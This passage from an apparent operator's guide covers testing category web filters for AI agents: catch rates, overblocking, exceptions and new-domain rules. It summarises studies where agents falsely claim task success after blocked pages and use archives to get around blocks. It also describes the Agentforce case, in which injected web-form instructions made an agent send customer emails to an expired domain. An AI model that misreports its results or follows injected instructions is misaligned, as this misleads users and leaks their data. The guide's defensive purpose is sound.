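The block missed 38 of the 400 sites, or 9.5%, but the miss rate for a given agent depends on which groups of sites it encounters. Suppose 70% of the agent's accidental encounters with forbidden sites would be in the first group, 10% in the second, 15% in the third and 5% in the last. Weighting each group's miss rate by its share of encounters gives about 3.6%, which is the right estimate for ordinary exposure. An attacker who wants to get the agent onto a forbidden site can choose one from the last group, where the block misses 25%, and can test it against the same service beforehand. Even 25% is too optimistic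 for a risk limit, because the attacker needs only one site that the block misses.

The operator should repeat the test after changing the supplier, the categories or the position of the check, and otherwise perhaps twice a year. Each test should include some new sites, because the supplier will probably correct the labels for any misses the operator reports, and the old sample would make the block look better than it is.

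## Measure what legitimate work the block stops

Forbidding more categories nearly always raises the catch rate, but it also blocks more of the sites the agent needs. A test on forbidden sites can't measure that loss, so the operator needs a second test on the agent's ordinary work.

### Wrong labels and correct ones

Some overblocking comes from wrong labels. If the service files a bridge club under gambling, the supplier can fix the problem by correcting the label. But a correct label can also stop legitimate work. A bookkeeping agent needs the website of the company's bank, which belongs under finance, and a medical researcher's agent may need a clinic's pages on sexual health, which belong under sex education. In these cases, the operator has to permit the category or make an exception for the site.

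Published overblocking rates often mix filter mistakes with refusals the filter was configured to make. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, a ruling against a US law on showing sexual material to minors online, the judge, Reed (2007), counted a refusal as overblocking only if the filter was not configured to block that material. Reed called a government expert's overblocking rates unreliable because they sometimes counted configured refusals as mistakes. AOL's filter, for example, offered only a choice of age ranges, and its setting for older teenagers also blocked violent content.

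Reed's definition suits a dispute about filter accuracy. An operator should count both kinds of refusal, because the bookkeeping agent can't reach the bank either way. The two kinds should be recorded separately because their remedies differ.

"Overblocking rate" can mean either the share of legitimate sites that are blocked or the share of blocked sites that are legitimate, which is 1 minus the precision. In a 2002 case about filters in public libraries, a government expert found that 7% to 15% of the blocked sites he analysed did not meet the products' own category definitions, according to a filing by the ACLU, which opposed the filters. That figure measures wrong labels among blocked sites, so it doesn't show what share of all legitimate sites the filters blocked.

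### What stricter settings cost

The clearest measurement of the trade-off is more than 20 years old. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2002, simulated teenagers' searches. They ran 24 health searches and six pornography searches, which returned 2,467 health sites, 516 pornography sites and 1,004 others. They then tested seven filters, each at two or three settings:

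| Setting | Pornography sites refused | Health sites refused |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

The strictest setting blocked four more of every hundred pornography sites than the loosest, and about 23 more of every hundred health sites. The choice of product mattered less. At the loosest setting, the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites.

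The averages don't show that the blocking was concentrated in certain topics. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites returned by some searches on sexuality, such as searches for condoms or safe sex. They would rarely have blocked an agent researching diabetes, but would often have blocked one researching contraception.

Stark, in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, gives results from the tests in the case that Reed decided. Stark designed the experiments, which used pages from search engines in 2005 and 2006. The "clean" pages contained no nudity and no reference to sex. The table shows six of the 15 combinations of filter and setting:

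| Filter and setting | Adult pages refused, Google's index | Clean pages refused, Google's index | Clean pages refused, results of popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, Mature Teen | 91.1% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| McAfee, Young Teen | 83.9% | 12.4% | 32.8% |
| SafeEyes | 83.8% | 3.3% | 16.5% |
| 8e6 | 81.7% | 9.4% | 25.1% |
| Net Nanny, Level 2 | 56.0% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Norton, Custom | 41.6% | 0.9% | 2.9% |

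SafeEyes and McAfee caught almost the same share of adult pages in Google's index, but McAfee blocked nearly four times as many clean ones. Some of that gap may come from settings that covered other subjects, as Reed objected. Still, an operator choosing between two services should compare how many legitimate sites each one blocks at a similar catch rate.

The refusal rate also depended heavily on the pages tested. SafeEyes refused 3.3% of clean pages drawn at random from Google's index, but 16.5% of clean pages returned by popular searches. An operator therefore needs to measure the rate on the pages their own agent opens rather than rely on somebody else's test.

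Only about 1.1% of the pages in each index were adult. Stark calculated that, at that rate, AOL's filter would refuse 22 or 23 clean pages for each adult page it caught, a precision of about 4%. An agent doing office tasks probably also encounters forbidden sites rarely, so most of the refusals in its log may be of legitimate sites even if the overblocking rate looks small.

Both studies are old, and Stark himself calls the data stale. Suppliers have since replaced or rebuilt the products, and the classifiers have probably improved. Most web traffic was unencrypted then, so a network filter could judge single pages. Many current checks read only the hostname, so a wrong label blocks the whole site. The general pattern has probably survived, because the last few forbidden sites that a filter misses tend to be the ones that most resemble legitimate sites, but nobody seems to have repeated either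 study with current filters.

### Evidence from current filters

The best recent evidence comes from schools. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) draws on filter records from 16 US school districts, which together logged over 1.9 billion blocks in a month. Pupils had trouble reaching analyses of the *Odyssey* and pictures for an art project. Thirteen districts supplied the categories behind the blocks. Games and social media were the most common, and neither pornography nor nudity was among the ten most-blocked categories in any of those districts.

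These records don't give an overblocking rate. The 1.9 billion includes advertisements and images within pages, and nobody counted the permitted requests or checked how many of the blocks were mistakes. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024), the reporters started with the districts that had banned the most books, so the sample isn't typical. The records also don't separate pupils from guests, who often get stricter rules. District staff said these stricter rules explained blocks on two sites, the dictionary merriam-webster.com and the US public health agency's cdc.gov.

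The records show that much of the unwanted blocking can happen even when sites are labeled correctly. Districts had deliberately blocked broad categories such as entertainment and social media, then created custom categories to unblock particular sites. One district's technology chief said early filters were "all terrible" but the most widely used ones now categorize sites well. His district still blocked more of the web than almost any other in the sample.

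Survey evidence supports the view that these refusals interfere with work. In a nationally representative survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, about 70% of teachers and students said that filters get in the way of assignments, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025). The figure measures how many people have had the problem, not how often they have it.

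Two newer audits cover related systems, though neither tested a web filter. Smith and colleagues, who studied advertising labels, found that at least one company had rated 44% of the news articles unsafe. For sites that publish breaking and general news, the share was 52%. An operator who used such labels to filter a research agent would block much of the news. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that the chatbot's controls refused some harmless homework questions, mostly ones containing a word associated with a forbidden category.

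### Why a refusal costs an agent more

Pupils in a California Spanish class who tried to open links to the broadcaster Telemundo saw a picture of a padlock, so they knew what was missing. Someone reading an agent's finished report may not know that a source was blocked, because the agent may have skipped it, used a worse one, or presented an incomplete answer as complete.

Some products encourage an agent to find an alternative when it can't use a site. Claude in Chrome may look for another way to finish the task, and OpenAI may tell its agent to try a different website when it can't verify a link. This is often what the user wants, since many facts appear on several sites. But some facts have only one authoritative source, such as a company's bank for its account balance.

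Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHeal*, measured what 13 models do when they can't open the page a user has named. They built a test web of 161 hosts and gave the agents each request in three versions: with the page available, with it blocked but a legitimate alternative elsewhere, and with it blocked and no legitimate alternative. Average success fell from 89.4% when the page was available to 43.7% when it was blocked.

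In the version with no alternative, a correct response gave no answer, identified the barrier, and asked the user for help if only the user could remove it. The models did so 58% of the time on average, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 88% and MiniMax-3.1-Flash at 19%. A model also failed if it rightly gave no answer but misidentified the barrier, so the remaining 42% were not all invented answers.

These results probably overstate the loss from a category block. Every obstructed task had a barrier at the page the user asked for, while a filter often blocks a page that the agent could do without. The researchers also filled the search results with misleading look-alike pages. Average success was higher, at 63.4%, on barriers recorded from real websites. The barriers were paywalls, dead links, login pages and similar obstacles. There seems to be no comparable test of agents behind a category filter.

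Under a category block, an agent can also complete a task in a way that shouldn't count as success. Liu and colleagues rewarded agents for finding an archived copy of a missing page. If the operator has forbidden the page's category, an agent that does the same thing is using the archive as a relay to get around the block. An operator who credits an agent for recovering from refusals should check how it recovered.

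Agents overstate their success after other failures too. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared the task complete in 99% to 100% of the runs that the researchers had disrupted. Between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses after a tool failed. Most came from prompts that forced a choice or asked the agent to hide the failure, and neutral prompts produced almost none in the first three models tested.

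Some simple changes can reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues added rules on access and a reporting checklist to the instructions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and its rate of honest reporting rose from 68.4% to 82.7%. It also helps if somebody can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false success fell to 3% of failures in a telecoms test where the simulated user could see whether the change had happened. An operator could similarly attach a list of refused pages to every report, taken from the filter's log rather than the agent's account.

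User reports add little. In *Please add WebFetchSafe tool*, a user of the programming tool Cursor complains that a cloud agent can't read an article named in its task because the site isn't on the allowlist. This confirms that web restrictions can stop legitimate work, but one complaint about an allowlist isn't enough to estimate how often a category blocklist does so.

### Replay logged tasks

The operator can measure how much legitimate work the block would stop by replaying past tasks in report-only mode, in which the filter records what it would refuse but lets everything through. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, did something similar for a network serving hundreds of research and education institutions. They compared the 1.79 million different names in a week of real DNS traffic with three lists of malicious domains. One list matched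 27 names, another 236 and the third 2,907, and no user lost access to anything during the study. The researchers couldn't easily tell why a name was on a list, so an operator should check that the log will include the category label as well as the refusal.

For an agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of a few hundred finished tasks, grouped by type of work. The tasks should come from a period without the block, because people stop asking for work that they expect to fail.
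2. Run every address from those tasks through the installed rule in report-only mode, and record the label and the rule that matched. AWS's alert rule, described earlier, can do this.
3. Set aside the failures that the websites caused.
4. Have a person sort the remaining refusals by cause.
5. Run the affected tasks again with the block on, and compare the results with those from runs without it.

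The third step matters because agents fail to open many pages even without a filter. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with a simple download tool in October 2026, and 21.5% returned an access-denied or rate-limit error. In the best run reported in *Avenir-Web* (2026), websites blocked 31 of 300 tasks before the agent could do anything. *FocusMem* (2026) classifies such obstacles, with separate headings for login pages, regional restrictions and sites that don't load. An operator who skipped this step would blame the category block for all these failures.

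Zhang also found that about a fifth of the pages returned with a success code lacked their main content, and some of these were block pages. If a filter sends its refusal notice with a success code, the agent may mistake the notice for the article. The operator should have the filter return an explicit error and then confirm that the agent's log records it as a refusal.

For the fourth step, the reviewer needs the task's instructions as well as the label:

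| What the reviewer finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Report it, and permit the site until the supplier corrects it |
| The label is right and the task needs the site | Permit the category for this agent, or make an exception |
| The label is right and the task doesn't need the site | Nothing, since the block worked |
| The site has inherited its host's label | Report it, or permit that hostname alone |
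| The site has no label | The default rule, which can be costly if it refuses all new domains |
| The refusal affected only an advertisement or image | Usually nothing, if the page still works |

Report-only mode can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the last step uses live runs. The operator should repeat some tasks several times without the block, because an agent's results vary from run to run. The person grading the results should not know which runs had the block on.

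### Count tasks as well as pages

A low refusal rate for pages can affect a large share of tasks. Suppose an agent opens 30 pages per task and the block refuses 2% of legitimate pages. If each page has the same chance of refusal, independently of the others, the chance that a task meets at least one refusal is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%.

The independence assumption does a lot of work here. In 1,000 such tasks the agent opens 30,000 pages, and the block refuses 600. How many tasks these refusals affect depends on how they cluster:

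| How the 600 refusals fall | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| One in each affected task | 600 (60%) |
| Independently | About 455 (45%) |
| Six in each affected task | 100 (10%) |
| All 30 pages in each affected task | 20 (2%) |

Refusals cluster in practice. If a task needs ten pages from one blocked site, a hostname check refuses all ten requests. Websites' own refusals show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) tried the same 1,902 home pages with eight configurations of automated browser, and each configuration was denied access to between 5.3% and 8.1% of them. If the denials had been independent, between 51% and 65% of the sites would have denied none of the eight configurations, but 86% denied none.

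When refusals cluster, a smaller share of tasks is affected on average, but the people affected lose more. At the 10% refusal rate that Richardson and colleagues found for some searches on sexuality, 96% of 30-page tasks would meet at least one refusal if refusals were independent. The operator should therefore report the share of tasks affected for each type of work, because a company-wide average could hide a researcher whose agent is almost useless.

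An affected task isn't always a lost one. Suppose the operator reruns the 455 tasks with the block on, with these invented results:

| Result with the block on | Tasks |
|---|---|
| As good as without the block | 340 |
| The agent stops and reports the refusal | 70 |
| The answer is worse and doesn't mention the refusal | 45 |

The block caused 115 of the original 1,000 tasks (11.5%) to fail. The 45 silent failures deserve the most attention, because the people who receive those answers have no reason to ask for an exception.

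### Approve exceptions without losing the block

The usual remedy for overblocking is to allow exceptions. Reed gave this as one reason to worry less about overblocking, since a parent can permit a site that the filter wrongly blocked. That works when a parent is available. Of the 16 school districts, three let pupils appeal a block directly, three let them ask through a teacher, and ten gave them no way to appeal.

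When requesting an exception is slow or impossible, people are more likely to bypass the filter. Three-quarters of teachers in the later survey said their students used workarounds. Office staff could do the same by running the agent on a personal laptop, where the operator's block and log don't apply. Few requests for exceptions may therefore mean that people have given up asking.

The person who approves an exception should be the one accountable for the harm the category was meant to prevent. For example, a finance manager could approve a bank's website for the bookkeeping agent. The agent may draft the request but must not be able to approve it, because an injected instruction can give it a convincing reason to open almost any site.

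Each exception should cover one hostname, for one agent, until a fixed date. Five new exceptions a week with no end date would add up to 260 in a year, and each would cover every page on its hostname, including pages that strangers add later. Because AWS's firewall applies its rules in order, the operator should put the rules that block malware and phishing ahead of the exceptions. Each exception is also worth testing in a new session. In *Network egress issues*, a user of Anthropic's Claude Cowork describes adding his own site to the permitted list and still getting a refusal until he started a new task.

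Instead of blocking a category, the operator can require a person's approval before the agent opens any site in it. Anthropic used to block financial sites in Claude in Chrome and now asks for approval instead. The safety page that describes the current rule gives no reason for the change, so the change isn't evidence that the old rule stopped too much work. That page also conflicts with Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, which still lists banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. A bookkeeper should test the agent on their own company's bank site before relying on either page.

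People who see too many permission prompts stop reading them, which OpenAI gives as a reason against overly strict site lists. According to Anthropic, Claude goes back to asking for permission at each step if it keeps running into blocks in its automatic mode. A rule that blocks too much could therefore produce more prompts than the operator planned for.

After adding exceptions, the operator should repeat the catch-rate test. An operator who uses the block as a risk limit also has to treat every excepted site as open to an attacker. The bookkeeping agent's exception permits the site where the agent could lose the most money, so that site needs another protection, such as a bank login that can view transactions but not make payments.

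## Set a rule for new and unlabelled domains

The tests in the last two sections mostly cover sites that a categorization service has had time to label. A site that went online this morning usually has no label yet, so whether the agent can open it depends on the default rule.

The gap affects ordinary categories as well as malicious sites. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of harmful domains, reports in its *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) that "casino" was the most common term in the names of new domains between October 2025 and March 2026, appearing in 261,665 of them. Some of these domains may belong to review sites or speculators, but an operator who forbids gambling and permits unlabelled sites would leave the real casinos accessible until they were labelled.

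New sites and unlabelled sites need separate rules. The 2020 audit showed that many unlabelled sites are old but obscure. Services usually measure the age of the registered domain, such as example.com, so an age rule misses an hour-old blog at newblog.example.com.

### What services mean by "new"

Suppliers differ on when they start treating a domain as new and for how long. Spamhaus lists a new domain for 24 hours. DNSFilter, which sells a DNS filter, describes three categories of new domains in *The Risks and Dangers of New Domains*. Palo Alto Networks advises its customers to block domains for 32 days after registration, according to *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021).

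| Rule | When the clock starts | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus, "Zero Reputation Domain" | Registration or first observation | 24 hours |
| DNSFilter, "Very New Domains" | Classification as new | 24 hours |
| DNSFilter, "New Domains" | Registration or transfer | 30 days |
| DNSFilter, "Newly Observed Domains" | First visit that DNSFilter or a partner records | 30 days |
| Palo Alto Networks' advice | Registration | 32 days |

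An operator comparing two products should ask which event makes a domain count as new, and how long that status lasts. If somebody registers a domain on 1 March and nobody visits it until 20 April, DNSFilter's "New Domains" category no longer covers it by then, but "Newly Observed Domains" covers it from 20 April to 20 May. A ten-year-old domain can also become "new" again for 30 days after a transfer.

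### Four possible rules

| Default rule | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Stops no legitimate work | Catches no forbidden site until the service labels it |
| Ask a person | Can use knowledge that the service lacks | Needs somebody available who can judge the site |
| Classify on demand | Decides within seconds or minutes | Makes errors, and may let the first visit through |
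| Refuse for a fixed period | Works without any judgement of the site | Refuses harmless new sites, and ends on a date that an attacker can work out |

Asking a person works best when that person already knows the site, for example because a supplier has just moved to a new domain. Someone who doesn't know the site has little basis for a decision, since a domain a few hours old has no reputation to check. An "ask" rule has to block the site when nobody is available to answer.

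On-demand classification may come too late to protect an agent. DNSFilter does not recommend blocking newly observed domains on the first visit, because every domain it encounters falls into that category at some point. It lets the visit through and has its models evaluate the domain, so an agent could read the page, and any injected instructions on it, before the result arrives. A stricter design would hold the request until the classifier returned a result.

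There is some evidence on how well such a classifier works, but it comes from a vendor. Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* (2022) describes a detector that examined about 2.6 million newly observed domains a day and flagged about 2,300, fewer than one in 1,000. Thirty days later, Palo Alto Networks or another security company had confirmed 37% of the flagged domains as malicious. This puts the detector's precision at 37%, or higher if some of the others were also malicious. Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious domains the detector missed, so its catch rate is unknown.

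The detector also looks for signs of attack in registration records and DNS traffic, which won't show that a site is a lawful casino. The classifier has to read the page to assign a subject label, as the language models described earlier do, and the agent may have to wait several seconds for the label.

A fixed refusal period avoids these problems because it needs only a date. Unit 42's *Newly Registered Domains* calls it best practice to block new domains, monitor them closely, or both. Whether blocking them is worthwhile depends on how many are harmful and how many harmless ones the agent needs.

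### How many new domains are malicious

The fullest recent count covers generic domains, those with endings such as .com and .top that don't belong to a country. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) estimates that malicious actors bought between 10% and 20% of those registered in 2025. The full report by Interisle (2026), a consulting firm, reaches these figures in three steps:

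1. Registries reported 84,961,989 new generic domains in 2025. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of them had appeared on blocklists, or 10.0%.
2. More will appear later. Interisle adds 2% of all registrations for the rest of 2026, which brings the total to about 10.1 million, or 12%. It bases this on the previous year, when 2.32 million domains registered in 2024 first appeared on the lists between June and December 2025.
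3. The lists miss some domains altogether. Researchers at ICANN, the body that oversees generic domains, found two more domains in the same registration batches for every three on a blocklist. Multiplying 10.1 million by 5/3 gives 16.8 million, or 20%.

Interisle got the 10% figure by counting the domains on eight blocklists and those named in a few large criminal cases. It counted each domain once, even if it was on several lists. It judged that about 98% of the listed domains belonged to attackers from the start, based on signs such as a listing within 90 days of registration, a brand name in the domain, or being part of an obvious batch. The other 2% appear to be hacked legitimate sites.

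The 20% is less certain, as Interisle acknowledges. It assumes that the unlisted domains in a batch are as malicious as the listed ones, and that the ratio from ICANN's sample holds for the whole year. Interisle looked for these unlisted domains itself under four endings and gives a percentage for three: 41% more domains in .loan, 38% in .pink and 63% in .gift. All three are below the 67% used in the projection, and using them instead would give a total of 16% to 19%. But ICANN's researchers left out batches of more than 1,000 domains, so their ratio may be too low.

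A narrower definition of "malicious" would change the result much more. Interisle counts every domain on its lists, including those linked to spam, scams and fake shops. Its sources listed 14.9 million domains of any age in 2025, while those used by the NetBeacon Institute, which tracks only phishing and malware, listed 375,311. Two blocklist providers, Spamhaus and SURBL, supplied most of Interisle's listings and also sponsored the study, though Interisle says that sponsors did not influence the findings.

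Estimates from companies that sell protection against malicious domains vary even more widely. Liu, Li and Xu put the malicious share of newly registered domains at 1.27%. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) cites another Palo Alto Networks figure of 70%, which includes domains that are merely suspicious or "not safe for work". The company has used "suspicious" for parked domains and sites with too little content to judge, which would do an agent no harm. *DarkDNS* also cites Akamai's figure of 20.1%, and Interisle cites Infoblox's figure of 25.1% for malicious and suspicious domains together.

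The problem seems to be growing. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* (2026) reports 57.1 million new domains between April and September 2026, up 21.8% on the previous six months. Listings of malicious or suspicious domains rose by 56.6% to 3.37 million, with a record 1.15 million in September. These totals can't be used to calculate the share of new domains that are malicious, because Spamhaus also lists older domains and will list some of the new ones later.

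### The cost of refusing them all

If a share s of new domains is malicious, refusing all new domains blocks (1 − s)/s other domains for each malicious one. That is nine others at Interisle's count of 10% and four at its projection of 20%.

The averages hide large differences between endings. Interisle's figures for some of the larger ones, as of 30 April 2026, give these ratios:

| Ending | New domains in 2025 | Share blocklisted and malicious | Others refused for each malicious one |
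|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 39.5 million | 4.9% | 19 |
| .xyz | 7.2 million | 3.8% | 25 |
| .top | 5.2 million | 34.6% | 1.9 |
| .info | 2.6 million | 21.5% | 3.7 |
| .mobi | 0.2 million | 62.8% | 0.6 |

An operator could refuse new .top and .mobi domains and treat new .com domains more leniently. That would interrupt fewer legitimate tasks, but the stricter rule would not cover .com, which had the most malicious registrations, at 1.9 million. The list of refused endings would also need regular updates. Between two consecutive half-years, Spamhaus recorded a 53% fall in listings under .top and a 279% rise under .cfd.

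These ratios also treat every refused domain as a loss. Refusing nine harmless domains costs nothing if the agent would never have opened them.

### What a waiting period catches

A refusal period is useful only if attackers use their domains before it ends, and the best recent evidence on timing is mixed. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, collected 1.52 million domains that VirusTotal first recorded between January and May 2026 and that at least five security products had flagged. They classed 89.3% as attackers' own domains and could calculate an age for 1.16 million of these:

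| Age when VirusTotal first recorded the domain | Share of attackers' domains |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 7.4% |
| Up to 7 days | 29.9% |
| Up to 60 days | 50% |
| Up to 403 days | 90% |

A 24-hour rule would have expired before VirusTotal first recorded the domain in over 90% of these cases, and a 30-day rule in at least half. But the table only shows when VirusTotal first recorded each domain, and the attack may have begun earlier. If an attacker started using a domain on its second day and VirusTotal recorded it on the fortieth, a 30-day rule would still have protected the agent for the first four weeks of the attack. A rule could therefore stop or delay a larger share of attacks than the table suggests.

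Phishing domains seem to be detected sooner. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains from 2021 to 2024 and judged that attackers had registered 66.1% of them for phishing. The median time from registration to blocklisting for these was 16.3 days. Refusing domains for 30 days after registration would have blocked more than half of these until they were blocklisted, and a block on phishing sites could then have taken over. The domains remained reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection, so a listed site may still be online.

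The date a domain first receives traffic is a more direct measure than the date it is detected. In Unit 42's data, malicious domains began to receive traffic an average of 5.57 days after registration. A few long-dormant domains probably raise that average, so many may start on the first day. The average still suggests that 24 hours is too short for an operator who wants more than a brief delay.

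### Domains that disappear within a day

Some domains exist so briefly that a categorization service may never record them. Services learn about many new generic domains from lists that registries publish once a day. If somebody registers a domain after one list is published and the registrar deletes it before the next, it appears on neither.

Sommese and colleagues looked for these domains in the public logs of newly issued security certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they found 6.8 million domains in the logs that were not yet on the daily lists. About 1%, or 68,042, never appeared on a daily list. Removing doubtful cases left 42,358 confirmed short-lived domains, over half of which disappeared within six hours. Two large registrars told the researchers that most early deletions follow abuse, account suspensions or payment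 fraud.

Ten blocklists together flagged only 5% of the confirmed domains, and 94% of those were listed after they had gone. The 1% is also a lower bound, because the researchers' method found only 99 of the 334 such domains that the registry for .nl, the Dutch country domain, knew of in the same period.

Blocking a supplier's "new domains" category stops only the domains that the supplier knows are new. A supplier that relies on the daily lists may return no age and no label for a domain registered two hours ago, and the default for unlabelled sites then applies. An operator who blocks new domains should therefore also block domains of unknown age.

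That second rule will affect some harmless sites, because many country registries restrict access to their lists and some don't publish registration dates. Even after combining several sources, Lim and colleagues found dates for only 76.3% of their domains.

### Attacks from older domains

An age rule doesn't stop an attacker who registers a domain and waits until it is old enough to pass. The attackers behind the SolarWinds breach, which reached many organizations through a software update, registered their control domain in 2018 and left it almost idle for two years. More ordinary criminals also wait. In late 2025 a Japanese registrar sold over a million .bond domains, almost all with machine-generated names, and Interisle reports that blocklists began adding them faster only in late March 2026. By then, all of them would have been old enough to pass a 30-day rule.

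Liu, Li and Xu tried to measure this practice. Their system picked out about 26,000 domains a day that had received little traffic for a long time before a surge. Of these, 3.8% were malicious, three times the share they give for new domains. The system selected old domains for suspicious behaviour, while the comparison group included new domains of every kind, so the figures don't show that old domains are generally more dangerous.

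It is hard to tell how many attackers wait on purpose. The 2.32 million domains from 2024 that reached blocklists after May 2025 were all at least five months old when they were listed, but some may have been used in attacks for months before anyone noticed. The result is similar for the operator, because the age rule stopped applying long before the domains were listed.

Attackers also take over sites that belong to somebody else, and estimates of how often depend heavily on the definition:

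| Study | Share classed as taken over | How the study decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | 33.9% of phishing domains | Everything that failed their tests for an attacker's own domain |
| Mashood and Nabeel | 10.7% of malicious domains | At least three years old, or very popular |
| Interisle | About 2% of blocklisted domains | Only domains registered in 2025 |

The highest figure is probably too high. The supposedly hacked domains in that study had a median age of only 86 days at detection, which is young for an established site, so some presumably belonged to attackers. The lowest figure excludes most established sites by design. Mashood and Nabeel's rule errs the other way, because it classes an attacker's own domain as hacked if the attacker waited three years. Whatever the true share, hacked sites pass an age rule on the first day of the attack. Most of the injected instructions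 described earlier would pass too, since job boards and shops are rarely new.

### Count the new domains the agent visits

Registration counts don't show how often an agent opens a new domain. Interisle's totals imply that around 3% of generic domains are less than a month old at any time, but these domains seem to receive a far smaller share of traffic. According to DNSFilter's *Report Finds New Domains Surpassed Malware as Top Threat Type in Q1* (2025), the company's network handles about 170 billion lookups a day and blocks 200 million as threats. DNSFilter's *Q1 2025 Security Report* (2025) attributes 57.2% of lookups in malicious categories to new domains. If lookups were counted the same way in both reports, about one in 1,500 lookups on the network was for a new domain.

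That estimate comes from a vendor's network, where people's devices make most of the lookups, many of them in the background. An agent that opens obscure search results or links from emails may encounter new domains much more often, while one that works in the same five business applications may never encounter any.

The operator can find out from the logs of the tasks used for the overblocking test:

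1. Reduce each hostname to its registered domain and remove duplicates.
2. Look up the registration date in the public record and calculate the domain's age on the day of the visit. Keep domains with no date as a separate group.
3. Note the label that the service returned at the time. A lookup made today may return a label that the service added later, which would hide the problem.
4. Have a person check the new and unlabelled domains soon after the visit, before sites disappear. Compare them with blocklists again two or three months later, since many malicious domains take that long to appear.
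5. Count the tasks that each possible rule would have interrupted.

Suppose an agent visited 5,000 domains, with these invented results:

| Domain on the day of the visit | Visited | Forbidden or malicious | Others refused for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days old | 20 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Age unknown, no label | 30 | 2 | 14 |
| Over 30 days old, no label | 300 | 6 | 49 |
| Over 30 days old, with a label | 4,650 | Not affected by these rules | – |

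Refusing domains under 30 days old would block 17 harmless sites out of 5,000 for this agent, which most operators could accept. Refusing every older site without a label would block 294 harmless sites to stop six bad ones, so on-demand classification is worth trying there first. The counts in the top rows are small, so the ratios are rough. With three bad domains out of 20, the 95% interval for the true share of bad domains runs from 5% to 36%.

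### Choose a rule for each group

An operator who mainly wants to reduce accidental visits can reasonably start by refusing domains that are under 30 days old or of unknown age, and classifying older unlabelled sites on demand. If the classifier's confidence is low, a person can decide, or the software can refuse the site when nobody is available. Legitimate new sites, such as one for the company's own product launch, can go through the exception process in the previous section. An exception for a new domain can end once the domain is 30 days old, unless the site still has no label.

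A blocklist used as a risk limit should refuse every unlabelled site, whatever its age, though even this won't stop every attack. Interisle found domains on sale for as little as $0.49, so an attacker can register several, publish something harmless on them and wait until they are old enough and have a label that lets them pass. A waiting period is still useful because it makes quick, disposable attacks harder.

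Before relying on either rule, the operator should test it by registering a cheap domain, publishing an ordinary page on a subject the service should recognize, and asking the agent to open the page the same day. Repeating the request after two days, a week and 31 days will show which rule applies at each age and how long the service takes to add a label. If the page opens on the first day, the supplier's "new domains" category probably starts too late, or the default for unlabelled sites is still set to allow.

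## Allow for site operators who seek a harmless label

A determined site owner can get a harmless label, and rules for new and unlabelled domains don't affect a site that already has one. The owner can buy a domain with a harmless label, ask the categorization service to change a bad label, show the service's crawler a harmless page, or publish on a large platform that the blocklist permits.

The catch rate from the sampling test doesn't predict how the block will perform against such a person, because most owners of the sampled sites did nothing to influence their labels. An attacker can test sites against the same service beforehand and use only one that passes. Suppose the block catches 95% of forbidden sites, and each site the attacker tries has an independent 5% chance of escaping. The chance that at least one of n sites gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 sites and 95% for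 60.

### Expired and resold domains

If the owner of a domain stops renewing it, the registrar eventually releases it and anyone can register it. The categorization service attaches its label to the domain name, so the new owner inherits the old label until the service checks the site again. That may take a long time, since the 2020 audit found that services rarely changed existing labels. *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, explains that the web has no built-in way to warn visitors that a domain has changed hands. Encryption doesn't protect visitors either, because the new owner can decrypt whatever they send to the site.

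In September 2025, the security company Noma showed how an expired domain could be used to get around limits on where an AI agent sends data. The agent ran on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, an outsider could put instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent could collect customers' email addresses and send them to an outside server. Salesforce's security policy restricted where data could go, but it still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, an expired domain. The researchers registered it for $5, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

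Salesforce's policy was an allowlist, so switching from a blocklist to an allowlist doesn't remove this weakness, but it does make it easier to manage. An allowlist may have only a few dozen names, so somebody can check who owns each one, which no operator can do for the millions of domains in a category database.

Infoblox, which sells DNS security, counted about 50,400 re-registrations of expired generic domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly 20% of all generic registrations. That share is plausible, because Interisle's total for 2025 works out at about 233,000 registrations a day. Criminals buy expired domains, but so do investors, security researchers and former owners, and Infoblox couldn't establish how many of the domains went into active use, so the share doesn't measure abuse. *Used domain names are valuable*, a comment from SIDN, the .nl registry, calls the findings largely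 unsurprising but the scale of criminal buying a concern.

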